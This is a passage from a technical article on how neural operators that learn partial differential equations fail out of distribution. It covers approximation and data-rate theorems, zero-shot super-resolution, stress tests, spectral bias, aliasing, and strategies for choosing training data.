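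A Fourier layer can have the same gap. In a simplified layer with one channel, sine modes and no nonlinearity, suppose the Fourier weights R act only on the first three modes, while the weight W acts on every mode. The layer then multiplies each low mode j by R(j) + W and each higher mode by W. The training data determine the three sums but not W, so a layer with W = 0.5 and suitable values of R fits the data perfectly and gives the same wrong answer for mode 10.

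A developer could add a penalty that pushes unused multipliers towards zero. That happens to be nearly right for heat, which smooths out fine detail, but it would be wrong for a wave that travels without losing strength, because its fine detail should survive. The developer cannot tell from the data which default is right, because the data contain no fine detail.

Real training inputs usually contain every mode, but the high ones may have very small amplitudes. If the outputs are noisy, the number of examples simple regression needs to estimate a mode's multiplier is inversely proportional to the square of the mode's typical amplitude. With inputs drawn by the recipe for Burgers' equation, a linear model would need about 3,800 times as many examples for the ten-cycle wave as for the one-cycle wave.

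de Hoop, Kovachki and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence Rates for Learning Linear Operators from Noisy Data*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. In one version, the expected squared error after N examples falls at least as fast as

N^(−(α′ + s)/(α + s + ½)),

where α measures the smoothness of the training inputs, α′ the smoothness of the test inputs and s how quickly the true multipliers shrink. Take α = 2 and s = 1. If the test inputs are as smooth as the training inputs, the exponent is 0.86, and by this rate a tenfold cut in squared error takes about 15 times as much data. If they are rougher, with α′ = 1, it takes about 56 times as much. Rougher training inputs improve the rate for a fixed kind of test input. The difference largely disappears when the multipliers shrink very fast, as they do for heat, but only if the researcher also builds a strong expectation of such shrinking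 into the method.

### What approximation theorems prove

Papers on neural operators often cite universal approximation theorems. Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021) proved one for the Fourier neural operator (FNO) in *On universal approximation and error bounds for Fourier Neural Operators*. For any continuous operator on periodic functions, any compact set of inputs and any tolerance ε > 0, there is an FNO that approximates the operator with error at most ε on every input in the set. Roughly, a set is compact if, for any chosen distance, every function in it lies within that distance of one of a finite number of its members.

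The proof first reduces the input and output to a finite number of modes, which introduces a small error. This leaves an ordinary function from one list of numbers to another, which a standard neural network can approximate. The last step is to show that an FNO can imitate this network and the two Fourier transforms around it.

The theorem shows that the design does not rule out a good answer. But it puts no useful limit on the size of the network, which in the worst case grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. Kovachki and colleagues proved much better bounds on the size for Darcy flow and for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, under suitable conditions. The compactness condition is also restrictive. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) notes that, because of this condition, the corresponding theorem for DeepONet does not cover most examples of practical interest, and proves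 a version without it.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the accurate network. Lu and colleagues noted in 2019 that the theorem behind DeepONet leaves out optimisation and generalisation errors. In the rod example, the set of profiles made from modes 1 to 10 with amplitudes up to 1 is compact, so a network exists that is accurate for all of them. The model that multiplies mode 10 by 0.5 also exists, and training data with three modes cannot distinguish the two. Rowan (2026) shows the same problem with small networks in *From inverse problems to neural operators*. Ten networks with different random starting values fitted the same noiseless data but tended to disagree outside the training region.

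Rowan concludes that a model generalises beyond its data only if its mathematical form includes the true relation and the data determine its parameters. The rod illustrates this strict standard. If the model's multiplier for mode j must have the form exp(−θj²), mode 1 alone determines θ, and θ determines every other multiplier, including the one for mode 10.

Even inside the training distribution, a finite number of examples limits the accuracy anyone can guarantee. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) proved in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that no learning method using N examples can guarantee a root-mean-square error that falls faster than about N^(−1/2) for every operator that networks can approximate efficiently. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data, whatever the architecture. For the largest error over a compact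 set of inputs, no method can guarantee a decrease at any power-law rate in N.

These are worst cases, and a particular operator may be easier to learn. In the Darcy tests of *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction*, raising the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000 cut the FNO's error from 3.14% to 0.45%. Training time also rose from 24 to 418 seconds, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

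### What discretisation invariance promises

A computer stores a function as values on a grid, and the choice of grid should not change the physics. But the output of an ordinary convolutional network depends heavily on the grid. A filter three points wide covers about 5% of the rod on a 64-point grid but about 1% on a 256-point grid, so the same weights perform a different operation. In an FNO, mode 3 is the same wave on both grids, and the number of weights doesn't depend on the grid.

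Discretisation invariance is the general form of this property. Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, define it to mean that outputs for different grids differ only by an error that shrinks towards zero as the grids are refined. They prefer the word "agnostic", because some error remains on any actual grid. They also show how to convert other architectures into neural operators. In a graph network, for instance, each point should count in proportion to the area it represents, so that regions with many points don't dominate the result.

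The promise is consistency, meaning that the output approaches the model's own answer for the continuous input as the grid becomes finer. That answer may be wrong. For example, the rod model that halves mode 10 gives nearly the same wrong answer on every fine grid.

Li and colleagues reported that the Fourier neural operator's error on Darcy flow stayed between 0.98% and 1.09% on grids from 85 to 421 points per side, while a convolutional network's rose from 2.5% to 11%. They trained and tested at the same resolution each time, so these figures show that the design works at many resolutions, but not whether a trained model stays accurate on a finer grid.

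Li and colleagues made that further claim separately. They trained an FNO on 64 × 64 grids and ran it on 256 × 256 grids without further training. They called this zero-shot super-resolution. *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator* (2026) still describes this ability as the "immediate consequence" of discretisation invariance.

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that discretisation invariance does not guarantee zero-shot super-resolution. Discretisation invariance concerns the input grid, whereas super-resolution requires correct outputs at points where the training data had none. They construct a family of simple linear operators for which one example is enough to predict perfectly on the training grid. On a grid m times finer, every method has an expected squared error of at least (a²/4)(1 − 1/m)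 for some operator in the family, where a is the smallest size the input can take. More training examples do not lower this bound, because the operators give the same outputs at every training grid point and differ in between.

The obstacle disappears if the true and predicted solutions are smooth, meaning that they cannot change too abruptly between neighbouring points. Subedi and Tewari can then bound the error on the fine grid by the error on the coarse grid plus a term for the gaps between the coarse grid's points. Solutions of the heat equation and many similar equations are smooth enough. However, this bound assumes that the new inputs come from the training distribution. A finer output grid for the rod would still leave the multiplier of mode 10 undetermined.

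## Finding where a neural operator fails

The gap in the rod model is easy to find because the model has one multiplier per mode, and anyone can compare the multiplier for mode 10 with the true value. A trained network has no parts that can be checked this way, so developers have to look for its gaps by experiment, changing one condition at a time to see which change raises the error.

### A stress test on five equations

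Shikhman did this for models of five equations. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation describes waves that act on themselves with strength κ. The Poisson equation describes steady states, such as the final temperature of a heated plate. The other three are the Navier–Stokes equations, the Black–Scholes equation and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos.

Shikhman tested five kinds of stress: parameters beyond the training range, new types of boundary condition (for Black–Scholes, new types of option payoff), a different grid, a longer forecast, and small noise in the input. For an earlier version of the study, Shikhman trained 200 FNOs on each equation. The table gives their average degradation factors. A dash means the stress did not apply or Shikhman did not test it.

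| Equation | Parameters | Boundary or payoff | Grid | Long forecast | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger | 3.91 | – | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Poisson | 1.97 | 1.50 | 18.19 | – | 11.13 |
| Navier–Stokes | 1.03 | – | 1.04 | 3.52 | 1.02 |
| Black–Scholes | 2.13 | 6.23 | 2.26 | – | 0.96 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | – | – | – | 1.61 | 0.96 |

The worst stress differs from equation to equation. A new grid multiplied the error by 18 on the Poisson equation but made almost no difference on the Schrödinger equation. Small input noise was harmless on four equations but multiplied the error by 11 on the fifth. A model's success under a stress on one equation is therefore weak evidence that it will handle the same stress on another.

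The text of the earlier version also describes a much larger failure on the Poisson equation, with new boundary values raising the error more than tenfold in severe cases. This contradicts its table of results, where the 200 factors have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.21. No set of 200 numbers with that mean and standard deviation can contain one above about 4.4, so the tabulated figure is safer to use.

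The Black–Scholes failure is better documented. The new payoff was a digital option, which pays 1 if the asset's price ends above a threshold and nothing otherwise, whereas most training payoffs were smooth. The equation is linear, so the price of two options held together is the sum of their separate prices. The trained networks did not generally have this property. Developers can test for this property without a reference solution by using the network to price two payoffs separately and together, then checking whether the separate prices add up to the combined price.

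The current version of the study compares FNOs with DeepONets and convolutional neural operators, using 750 models in all. The FNO had the lowest in-distribution error on all five equations, but the ranking often changed under stress. On Black–Scholes, DeepONet started with the highest error and degraded least. The convolutional operator, which had been steady when the Poisson grid changed, degraded substantially when the Schrödinger grid changed. All three did badly on long Navier–Stokes forecasts. Shikhman explains these patterns by how well each architecture suits each equation. The explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not test them.

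All the models were small and trained on only 128 to 512 examples, with the Navier–Stokes models trained on the fewest. A larger model with more data could have quite different factors and a different worst stress, so the results are most useful as a list of things to check.

### Errors that build up over a forecast

When a model steps through time on its own output, its errors can build up. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let L be the largest factor by which a step magnifies an error already present in its input. After n steps, the error is at most

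δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

If δ is 1%, the limit after 20 steps is 9% for L = 0.9, 20% for L = 1 and 57% for L = 1.1. An ordinary test of one-step accuracy measures only the typical size of δ, so two models with the same test score can have very different errors after 20 steps. The one-step error can also grow as the forecast drifts, because the model receives states unlike its training data and its predictions from them may be much less accurate.

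In Shikhman's Navier–Stokes tests, the FNO's error at about five times the training horizon averaged 3.5 times its one-step error. In many of the predicted flows, vortices were in the wrong places or smeared out.

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky factor of 1.61 seems small for a chaotic system, in which two nearly identical starting states soon lead to different solutions, but it doesn't show that the forecast is useful. Relative error largely stops growing once a forecast is worthless. A prediction of the right overall size that is unrelated to the truth has a relative error of about 141%, and a prediction of zero everywhere has 100%. If the error was already large at the start, a forecast can be useless even though its error grew by only a small factor.

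Shikhman also found that the model's long forecasts settled into weaker, smoother oscillations than the true ones. This damping probably explains the low factor for input noise too. The real system is chaotic and would magnify a small disturbance, so the model's apparent robustness to noise is an error.

To find out why a forecast drifts, developers can restart the model from the correct state late in the run. If the next step is as accurate as the first step was, the drift comes from feeding the model its own inaccurate predictions. If it is less accurate, the late states are unlike the model's training data.

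### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth, low-frequency structure first and fine detail poorly. The rod model shows one reason for it. Under plain gradient descent, the error in a mode's multiplier shrinks at a rate proportional to the average squared amplitude of that mode in the training inputs. For the Burgers' equation inputs described earlier, the ten-cycle wave's multiplier takes about 3,800 times as many training steps to learn as the one-cycle wave's, even if the data contain no noise. A developer who stops training when the total error looks small will stop long before the network has learned the ten-cycle wave's multiplier.

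The total error can also hide the problem during testing. When Shikhman moved the Navier–Stokes models from a 64 × 64 grid to a 128 × 128 grid, the total error grew by a factor of only 1.04, but nearly all the added error lay in the fine detail that the new grid made visible. Suppose a model has a 5% error on the coarse grid, and the new detail holds 0.02% of the solution's energy (its summed squared amplitude). The model can then miss all of that detail and the error rises only to 5.2%. Whether this matters depends on the use, but it would matter to someone studying small eddies.

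Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, tested the effect of frequency separately from other changes. Their equation describes a wave on a string whose material varies along its length,

∂²u/∂t² = ∂/∂x( c(x)² ∂u/∂x ),

where c(x) is the local wave speed. The models receive c and the starting shape and predict the shape at a fixed later time. In one test, the starting shapes contained higher frequencies than any in training. In the other, the starting shapes stayed the same in kind and the smoothness of c changed.

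| Modes kept in each Fourier layer | In-distribution error | Higher input frequencies | Changed smoothness of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.207 | 1.298 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.199 | 1.356 | 0.059 |
| 32 | 0.239 | 1.467 | 0.060 |

These are relative errors for the FNO. At higher input frequencies its error exceeded 1, which is the error from predicting zero everywhere. The errors were spread over a band of middle and high modes. A DeepONet degraded more gradually, though it was less accurate in-distribution.

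Letting the network keep more modes did not help, probably because, as in the rod example, training data without fine detail cannot determine the weights that act on such detail. The wave equation also makes extrapolation hard. If the wave speed is 1 everywhere, mode k is multiplied by cos(kπT) by time T. This multiplier swings between −1 and 1 as k grows, so a network without the formula can learn little about the high modes from the low ones.

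Xie and Luo conclude that both models are stable when the smoothness of c changes, but their test is weak. The FNO's error fell to less than a third of its in-distribution level, so the shifted cases were evidently easier than the ordinary ones and provide little evidence about harder materials. The study also used only one random seed, and its FNO, with a 20% in-distribution error, is not a strong model. The jump to 1.36 is too large for these limits to explain, but the small differences between 8, 16 and 32 modes could be due to chance.

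### What a change of grid does

A periodic grid with r points can represent waves of up to r/2 cycles. Faster waves appear on the grid as slower ones, which is called aliasing. A wave with n cycles, where n lies between r/2 and r, looks like one with r − n cycles. For example, cos(2π·40x) and cos(2π·24x) have the same value at every point of a 64-point grid, but they differ on a 128-point grid.

Aliasing can also arise inside a network, because the nonlinearity in a Fourier layer creates new frequencies. If it produces a 40-cycle wave, the next layer receives a 24-cycle wave on a 64-point grid but the correct 40-cycle wave on a 128-point grid. The same weights then compute something different on the two grids, and training on the coarse grid has adapted them only to the aliased wave.

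A finer grid changes both the point spacing and the amount of detail in the data. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) tested the two changes separately, using FNOs for Darcy flow, Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations.

To isolate the effect of grid spacing, they filtered the Darcy data to keep only frequencies up to 8, which even their coarsest grid, 16 × 16 points, could represent. Models trained on one grid still made larger errors on the others. Much of the added error was at frequencies above 8, which were absent from both the training and test data. To isolate the effect of fine detail, they kept a 128 × 128 grid and changed only the filter. A model trained on frequencies up to 8 put false energy into higher frequencies whether or not the test data contained them. The other two equations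 gave the same pattern.

They then changed both together, as a user would. The table gives the mean squared error on Darcy flow, in units of 10⁻⁴, averaged over three seeds.

| Points per side in training | Test: 16 | Test: 32 | Test: 64 | Test: 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every model did best on the grid it was trained on, and its error grew as the test grid became coarser or finer. Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that zero-shot super-resolution is unreliable, and the table supports this, but the loss of accuracy varies a good deal. The typical error, calculated by taking square roots, grew by a factor of 2.4 from 16 to 128 points but by only about 14% from 32 to 64, which some users could accept.

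Several proposed repairs failed. Computing the nonlinearity on a temporarily finer grid removes much of the aliasing inside the network, but the errors on new grids remained, so internal aliasing was not the main cause. A penalty for violating the physical equation made the models less accurate. Two designs that limit the network to a fixed band of frequencies, one of them the convolutional neural operator, avoided the false ripples but could not predict detail finer than that in their training data. These designs still had lower average errors than the ordinary FNO on the Navier–Stokes data, where low frequencies hold most of the energy.

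### Training on several grids

Training on several resolutions at once was the repair that worked. Mixing all four resolutions helped on each of them, whereas mixing two helped mainly on those two. Most of the examples in the four-resolution mixture could come from the coarse grids, which take less compute. Compared with training only on the finest grid, one such mixture reduced dataset size by 96% to 98%, and training time by 86% for Darcy flow, 56% for Navier–Stokes and 3% for Burgers' equation. A DeepONet also improved, but it needed a more even mixture.

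Training on several grids is no longer zero-shot, because it requires at least a few solutions computed on the fine grid. It also leaves open how much of the training data should come from each grid. Sakarvadia and colleagues caution that the size of the errors varied widely between types of processor, although training on several grids performed best on all of them.

### When super-resolution can work

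Subedi and Tewari illustrated their theorem on the limits of zero-shot super-resolution by training an FNO on 128-point outputs from one of the operators on which every method fails. Its relative error was 0.7% on that grid, 96% on 256 points and 123% on 512. This is an extreme case, because the operator gives every grid point its own random sign. A more natural example is Burgers' equation without viscosity, whose solutions develop shocks, or sudden jumps. The error for that equation rose from 5.8% to 16% and then 20%, and was worst near the shocks.

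Their positive result requires every true and predicted solution w to satisfy a smoothness condition named after Hölder,

|w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c |y₁ − y₂|^α,

for some constant c and an exponent α between 0 and 1. If the training grid has N points per side in d dimensions, and the test grid is a uniform refinement of it, the mean squared errors satisfy

E_fine ≤ 2 E_coarse + 8c² d^α N^(−2α).

The resolution of the test grid doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the training grid limits the result. In two dimensions with c = 1 and α = 1, the last term is 0.0625 for a 16-point training grid and 0.001 for a 128-point one. Doubling N cuts this term to a quarter when α = 1, but only halves it for rougher solutions with α = ½.

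This bound is compatible with the failures that Sakarvadia and colleagues found, because it limits the error without requiring it to stay the same. Solutions of Darcy flow are known to satisfy a condition of this type away from the boundary, even if the permeability changes abruptly. But the predictions must satisfy it too, with the same c, which for an FNO depends on the trained weights. A network that produces ripples between the training points has a large c, which makes the guarantee weak. This form of the bound also assumes that the model receives the input function everywhere. If the model receives it only on a grid, the bound needs another error term.

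Developers who know that their solutions are smooth can therefore try the operator on a somewhat finer grid, as long as they check its output against a few fine-grid solutions. Those who routinely need several resolutions, or whose solutions contain shocks, should train it on data at several resolutions.

### Predicting the error from the input

A test under shift normally needs correct solutions for the shifted cases. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, try to do without them. They work with the Poisson equation on a periodic square, whose solution operator multiplies each mode i of the input by 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ grows with the square of the frequency. Their model is a learned function h(λ) that should equal 1/λ. The squared error in the slope of the solution is then exactly

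Σᵢ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² |fᵢ|²,

where fᵢ is the amplitude of mode i in the input. Each term combines how wrong the multiplier is with how much of that mode the input contains. The second part is known before anyone solves the equation.

The neural operator was trained on frequencies up to 12 and tested on inputs with frequencies up to 28. A measure based on the training band had a correlation of only 0.31 with the actual error, while the amount of input energy outside the band had a correlation of 0.94. In another experiment, every input stayed inside the training band. The average multiplier error, relative to the size of the input, was 2.8 times as large for inputs near the top of the band as for low-frequency ones.

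Dong and Cheng also report a correlation of 1.000 between the error inside the band and one of their predictors. This is expected, because the predictor is the error formula itself. Computing it requires the true multipliers 1/λ, and anyone who has them can solve the equation directly.

The energy outside the training band is the more useful measure, since computing it requires only the input and a record of the training frequencies. In the rod example, about 4% of the energy of sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(10πx) lies outside the first three modes. This is a reason to suspect the prediction, but it doesn't determine the size of the error, which depends on the unknown multiplier.

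The method has so far been tested on an easy case, the periodic Poisson problem, in which the modes do not interact. Turbulent flow is harder because low frequencies generate high ones over time, so an input whose spectrum is well covered by the training data can still lead to an unfamiliar solution. Xie and Luo's string has a milder version of this problem, because its varying wave speed also mixes the modes.

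### Worst-case perturbations

Random noise is a weak test of robustness. A worst-case perturbation is the small change to the input, of a given size, that raises the error most. For a linear model, it is the combination of modes the model gets most wrong. Suppose the rod model has 63 modes and is wrong only in mode 10, which it should remove but instead multiplies by 0.5. A perturbation of size ε entirely in mode 10 adds an error of 0.5ε. Random noise of the same total size spreads over all 63 modes and typically adds about 0.06ε, an eighth as much.

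Shikhman's worst case is the highest error over a fixed set of noise settings. A search for the most harmful perturbation would probably increase the Poisson error by more than the reported factor of 11. That factor is striking because the exact Poisson solution smooths out noise and hardly changes. But the error was low to begin with, so the noisy predictions may still have been useful.

For a nonlinear network, developers can search by gradient ascent, changing the input step by step in the direction that increases the error. They need the correct solution for each changed input, so the search takes a lot of computation unless the solver is fast or its gradients are available. The search is worth doing if the surrogate will be used for design, because an optimisation program that looks for the shape with the lowest predicted drag will tend to select shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates.

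### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Low total error, but fine detail is missing | Spectral bias, or too little fine detail in the training data | Measure the error in each frequency band and divide it by the true energy in that band |
| Error jumps when inputs are rougher, on the same grid | Input frequencies absent from training | Filter the high frequencies out of the same inputs, solve again and see whether the error falls |
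| Ripples or stripes appear on a new grid | Grid spacing absent from training, possibly with aliasing | Filter the data to frequencies that both grids can represent, then compare the two grids |
| First steps are accurate, but the forecast drifts | Build-up of the model's own errors | Restart from a correct late state; the next step should be accurate |
| Forecast fails even after such a restart | Late states unlike the training data | Compare one-step errors from correct states early and late in the run |
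| Long forecast is stable but too smooth | Excessive damping | Start the model and the solver from the same two nearly identical states and compare how fast each pair separates |
| A linear equation's model fails on a new boundary condition or payoff | Training on too narrow a family of conditions | Check whether the prediction for a sum of inputs equals the sum of the predictions |
| Small noise raises the error sharply | Wrong response in a few modes | Add one mode at a time at fixed size, then search for the worst combination |
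| Retrained copies disagree on shifted cases but agree on ordinary ones | Training data that do not determine the answer there | Add a few solved cases from the shifted region and see whether the copies converge |

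## Choosing the training data

When a developer finds through a stress test that a model fails because its training data lacks certain cases, they can generate those cases if they have a simulator. But each case requires a run of the solver, and the developer often only partly knows the conditions in which the model will be used. For the cooling rod, suppose that most users will ask about k between 1 and 5, some may ask about higher values, and the developer can run only three simulations.

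### Spending a fixed simulation budget

The simplest response is to widen the range of the training data. A quadratic curve through simulations at k = 1, 3 and 5 has an error of at most 0.018 between 1 and 5, but 0.219 at k = 7.5. If the developer simulates k = 1, 4.5 and 8 instead, the error at 7.5 falls to 0.018, but the largest error between 1 and 5 triples to 0.054. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many users go beyond 5. A more flexible model and more simulations would reduce the loss of accuracy between 1 and 5, but the same number of examples always leaves larger gaps when spread over a wider range.

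If the range of conditions is known, some of the simulations should be run at its edges, because random sampling tends to miss them. Suppose a model has six independent conditions and the developer draws 100 random simulations. About 11% of new cases from the same distribution will lie outside the sampled range on at least one condition. Simulating every combination of the lowest and highest values takes 64 runs and ensures that no new case lies outside the sampled range, but those runs provide no information about the interior.

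Active learning suits a developer who doesn't know where the model will be weak. One common version, which *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025) describes, uses a committee of models:

1. Train several models on the simulations available so far.
2. Generate many candidate inputs without solving them.
3. Score each candidate by how far the models' predictions lie from their mean.
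4. Run the solver on the candidates with the highest scores, add the results to the training data and repeat.

The four rules compared in the first section could form such a committee. Their predictions match on the training values but differ at k = 7.5, so the next simulation would be run at a high k.

However, a committee can agree on a wrong answer. If every member starts with a multiplier of zero for mode 10 and the training data contain no mode 10, the members will agree on rough inputs even where they are all wrong. Instead of using a committee, *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) substitutes each prediction into the equation and runs new simulations where the mismatch is largest, which requires knowing the equation.

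Subedi and Tewari point out that active learning is realistic for surrogates because developers can run the solver on any suitable input, whereas researchers in many other fields must take the cases that occur. They report that active learning has a substantial theoretical advantage over random sampling, at least for linear operators. For example, random smooth inputs contain very little of a ten-cycle wave, but a developer who can choose the input can simulate that wave at full amplitude.

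Actively chosen cases make a poor test set because they over-represent the kinds of cases an earlier model handled poorly. The developer should draw the test cases separately, from the stated conditions of use. If no simulator exists, the developer can only reweight existing data.

### How the training distribution affects error elsewhere

Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, treat the training distribution as something to optimise. Their analysis starts from a simple inequality. Let G* be the true operator, G the model, ν the training distribution and ν′ a target distribution. Then

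average error under ν′ ≤ average error under ν + (Lip(G*) + Lip(G)) · W₁(ν, ν′).

Lip(G), the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which G can magnify a difference between two inputs. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Per unit of distance between inputs, the model's error can change by at most the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. Moving the cases by an average distance W₁ can therefore raise the average error by at most that sum times W₁.

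Users usually bring more than one kind of case, so Guerra and colleagues average over a family Q of target distributions. The squared-error version is

Err_Q(G) ≤ Err_ν(G) + √(mean of c²) · √(mean of W₂(ν, ν′)²),

where both means run over the targets ν′ in Q. The terms are:

- **Err_Q(G)**, the squared error averaged over the cases in each target distribution and then over the targets.
- **Err_ν(G)**, the average squared error on the training distribution.
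- **W₂(ν, ν′)**, a Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and so gives long moves more weight.
- **c**, which equals L√(4L²(m + m′) + 16(‖G*(0)‖² + ‖G(0)‖²)). L is the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, and m and m′ are the mean squared sizes of the inputs under ν and ν′.

The bound is therefore low if the model can learn the training distribution well, the distribution is close to the targets on average, and its inputs are not too large.

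The bound can be very loose. One example is the quadratic model of the rod, with training values of k spread evenly from 1 to 5 and a single target at 7.5. The Lipschitz constants over this range are about 0.30 for the true curve and 0.25 for the quadratic, and W₁ is 4.5, so the first inequality limits the error to about 2.5. The actual error is 0.22, and no peak temperature can exceed 1. A bound this loose is useless as a safety margin, but it may still help to rank training distributions.

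### Two ways to search for a training distribution

The first algorithm works on the target error directly. It is a bilevel method, meaning that one optimisation runs inside another:

1. Describe the training distribution by a few parameters, such as the covariance of a Gaussian.
2. Fit the model to samples from the current distribution.
3. Measure its error on cases from the targets, and solve an auxiliary "adjoint" equation to find how that error would respond to changes in the fitted model.
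4. Combine the two results into a gradient and move the parameters in the direction that lowers the target error.
5. Repeat until the improvement stops.

Guerra and colleagues derived this algorithm for kernel regression, in which the fitted model solves a linear system, and have not extended it to neural networks. It also needs correct answers for some target cases. In their tests on standard mathematical functions, training on the optimised distribution gave clearly better models for the same number of training examples. The gains became "more modest" once they counted the function evaluations used in the search.

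The second algorithm minimises the bound and works with any kind of model, including neural operators:

1. Choose a starting distribution and an assumed upper limit on the model's Lipschitz constant.
2. Train the model on samples from the current distribution.
3. Keep the model fixed and choose the distribution that minimises the right-hand side of the bound.
4. Return to step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

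Neither step can raise the bound, but the true target error may still rise. Step 3 also differs from active learning in that its first term favours inputs on which the current model is already accurate, so only the distance term favours inputs close to the targets.

Guerra and colleagues applied this algorithm to Darcy flow with 20 target distributions, adjusting only the average log-conductivity of the training materials. The relative error on the targets fell to about 4% over several rounds. They define this error as a ratio of squares, so it corresponds to roughly 20% in the unsquared measure used for the Darcy results above. Each round trained on 200 new solutions, so eight rounds used at least 1,600. They do not report results for a model trained on 1,600 solutions drawn directly from the 20 targets, which would be a fair comparison.

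Another experiment shows how much the choice can matter. In electrical impedance tomography, technicians apply voltage patterns to the surface of an object, measure the resulting currents and infer the conductivity inside. Guerra and colleagues trained four copies of a neural operator for this task. Each copy trained on 4,096 examples, with voltage patterns from a different narrow band of frequencies. They tested all four on patterns from the whole range, π/2 to 7π.

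| Training band | Error in the same band | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 to π | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| 7π/2 to 4π | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 5π to 11π/2 | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 13π/2 to 7π | 1.7% | 13.2% |

Each band covers a thirteenth of the range, yet the error over the whole range varies twelvefold between the models. A developer who chose by in-distribution error would take the last model, whose error over the whole range is twice that of the third. Closeness alone is not a reliable guide either, since the second band lies exactly in the middle of the range but the third gave the better model, perhaps because the network learned that band more accurately. The 6.6% and 7.8% errors come from one training run each, so the difference between them could be due to the random seed. The comparison also leaves out a model trained on the whole range, which developers would naturally choose if they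 could.

### When the targets are not known beforehand

Both algorithms require the developer to write down the family of targets in advance. This is reasonable for an engineering surrogate with a stated set of uses, but much less so for a climate model or a search for new materials, which are partly meant to reach cases that nobody has described. If the family leaves out the cases users actually bring, the optimisation may move the training data away from those cases.

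An earlier bound makes a different assumption. Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation*, take the training distribution as given and consider one shifted distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of it. They do not need to know which distribution it is, only how far away it can be. With high probability,

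error under shift ≤ K · (training error + ε + sampling terms),

where K depends on the Lipschitz constants of the loss, the true operator and the network.

This result covers finite training sets, whereas Guerra and colleagues bound the error in terms of the expected error under the training distribution, which a developer can only estimate. But it requires Gaussian training inputs, and its main sampling term can shrink very slowly as the training set grows. For one class of inputs that Lara Benitez and colleagues consider, increasing the training set from a thousand to a million examples reduces that term by only about 30%. For a standard neural operator, their estimate of the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They acknowledge that these estimates are not tight.

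They used the bound to support a new architecture, which skips layers at random during training, and tested it on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a fixed frequency. The network predicts the wave field from a map of wave speeds. When only the smoothness of the map changed, the FNO's error was about 33% for rougher maps and 55% for smoother ones. When the range of speeds and the directional structure also changed, the FNO's error on smooth maps was 110% to 118%, compared with 41% to 56% for the new architecture. The new architecture was much better, but its predictions were still too poor to make up for the missing training data.

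### Pretraining on many equations

Developers of PDE foundation models cannot be sure how their models will be used, so they train on as much physics as they can. They pool simulations of different equations, coefficients and starting states because they expect processes such as diffusion and advection (transport by a flow) to recur across systems. *PDEformer-2* (2025) draws on eight general types of equation and randomises the coefficients, so each training sample has a different equation. Park and colleagues describe other collections: more than 100,000 simulated trajectories for DPOT, 1.8 terabytes of data for GPhyT, and 19 physical scenarios, from astrophysics to acoustics, for Walrus.

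Users normally adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training from the pretrained weights on solutions of their own equation. A model pretrained on diffusive equations might learn the pattern that the rod's multipliers follow, for instance. If the new equation describes waves, the new data would have to correct what the model learned. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned on sparse or noisy data may predict outcomes that are statistically likely but physically impossible.

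The number of new simulations needed depends on the equation and the accuracy required. *AOT-POT* reports fine-tuning on waves in a layered material, which were absent from its pretraining data. The error was 21% with 16 training samples and 7% with 128. *RD-JEPA* (2026) used only 1, 5 or 10 trajectories for each of three reaction–diffusion equations left out of pretraining. In every case, the pretrained model had a lower average error than the same architecture trained from scratch, although the new equations belonged to the same broad class as the old ones. *MORPH* (2025) used 128 trajectories per dataset and reports stable forecasts, with fine detail missing towards the end in one case. It was tested on new flows governed by equations already in the pretraining data, so its results are not evidence about unseen equations.

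Pretraining helped less for materials under extreme loading, such as those that fracture. In *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026), models trained from scratch had at most about twice the error of fine-tuned foundation models, and the gap shrank as the training set grew.

Pretraining can also increase a model's error. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, compared pretrained and untrained starting points for five architectures on eight equations, keeping the model size the same. Pretraining raised the error in 15 of the 40 combinations, and the average effect was slightly negative. It cut Poseidon's error by 38% on one equation but nearly tripled it on the Fisher–KPP equation. Fisher–KPP was the easiest equation for most of the models, so the absolute increase may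 have been small.

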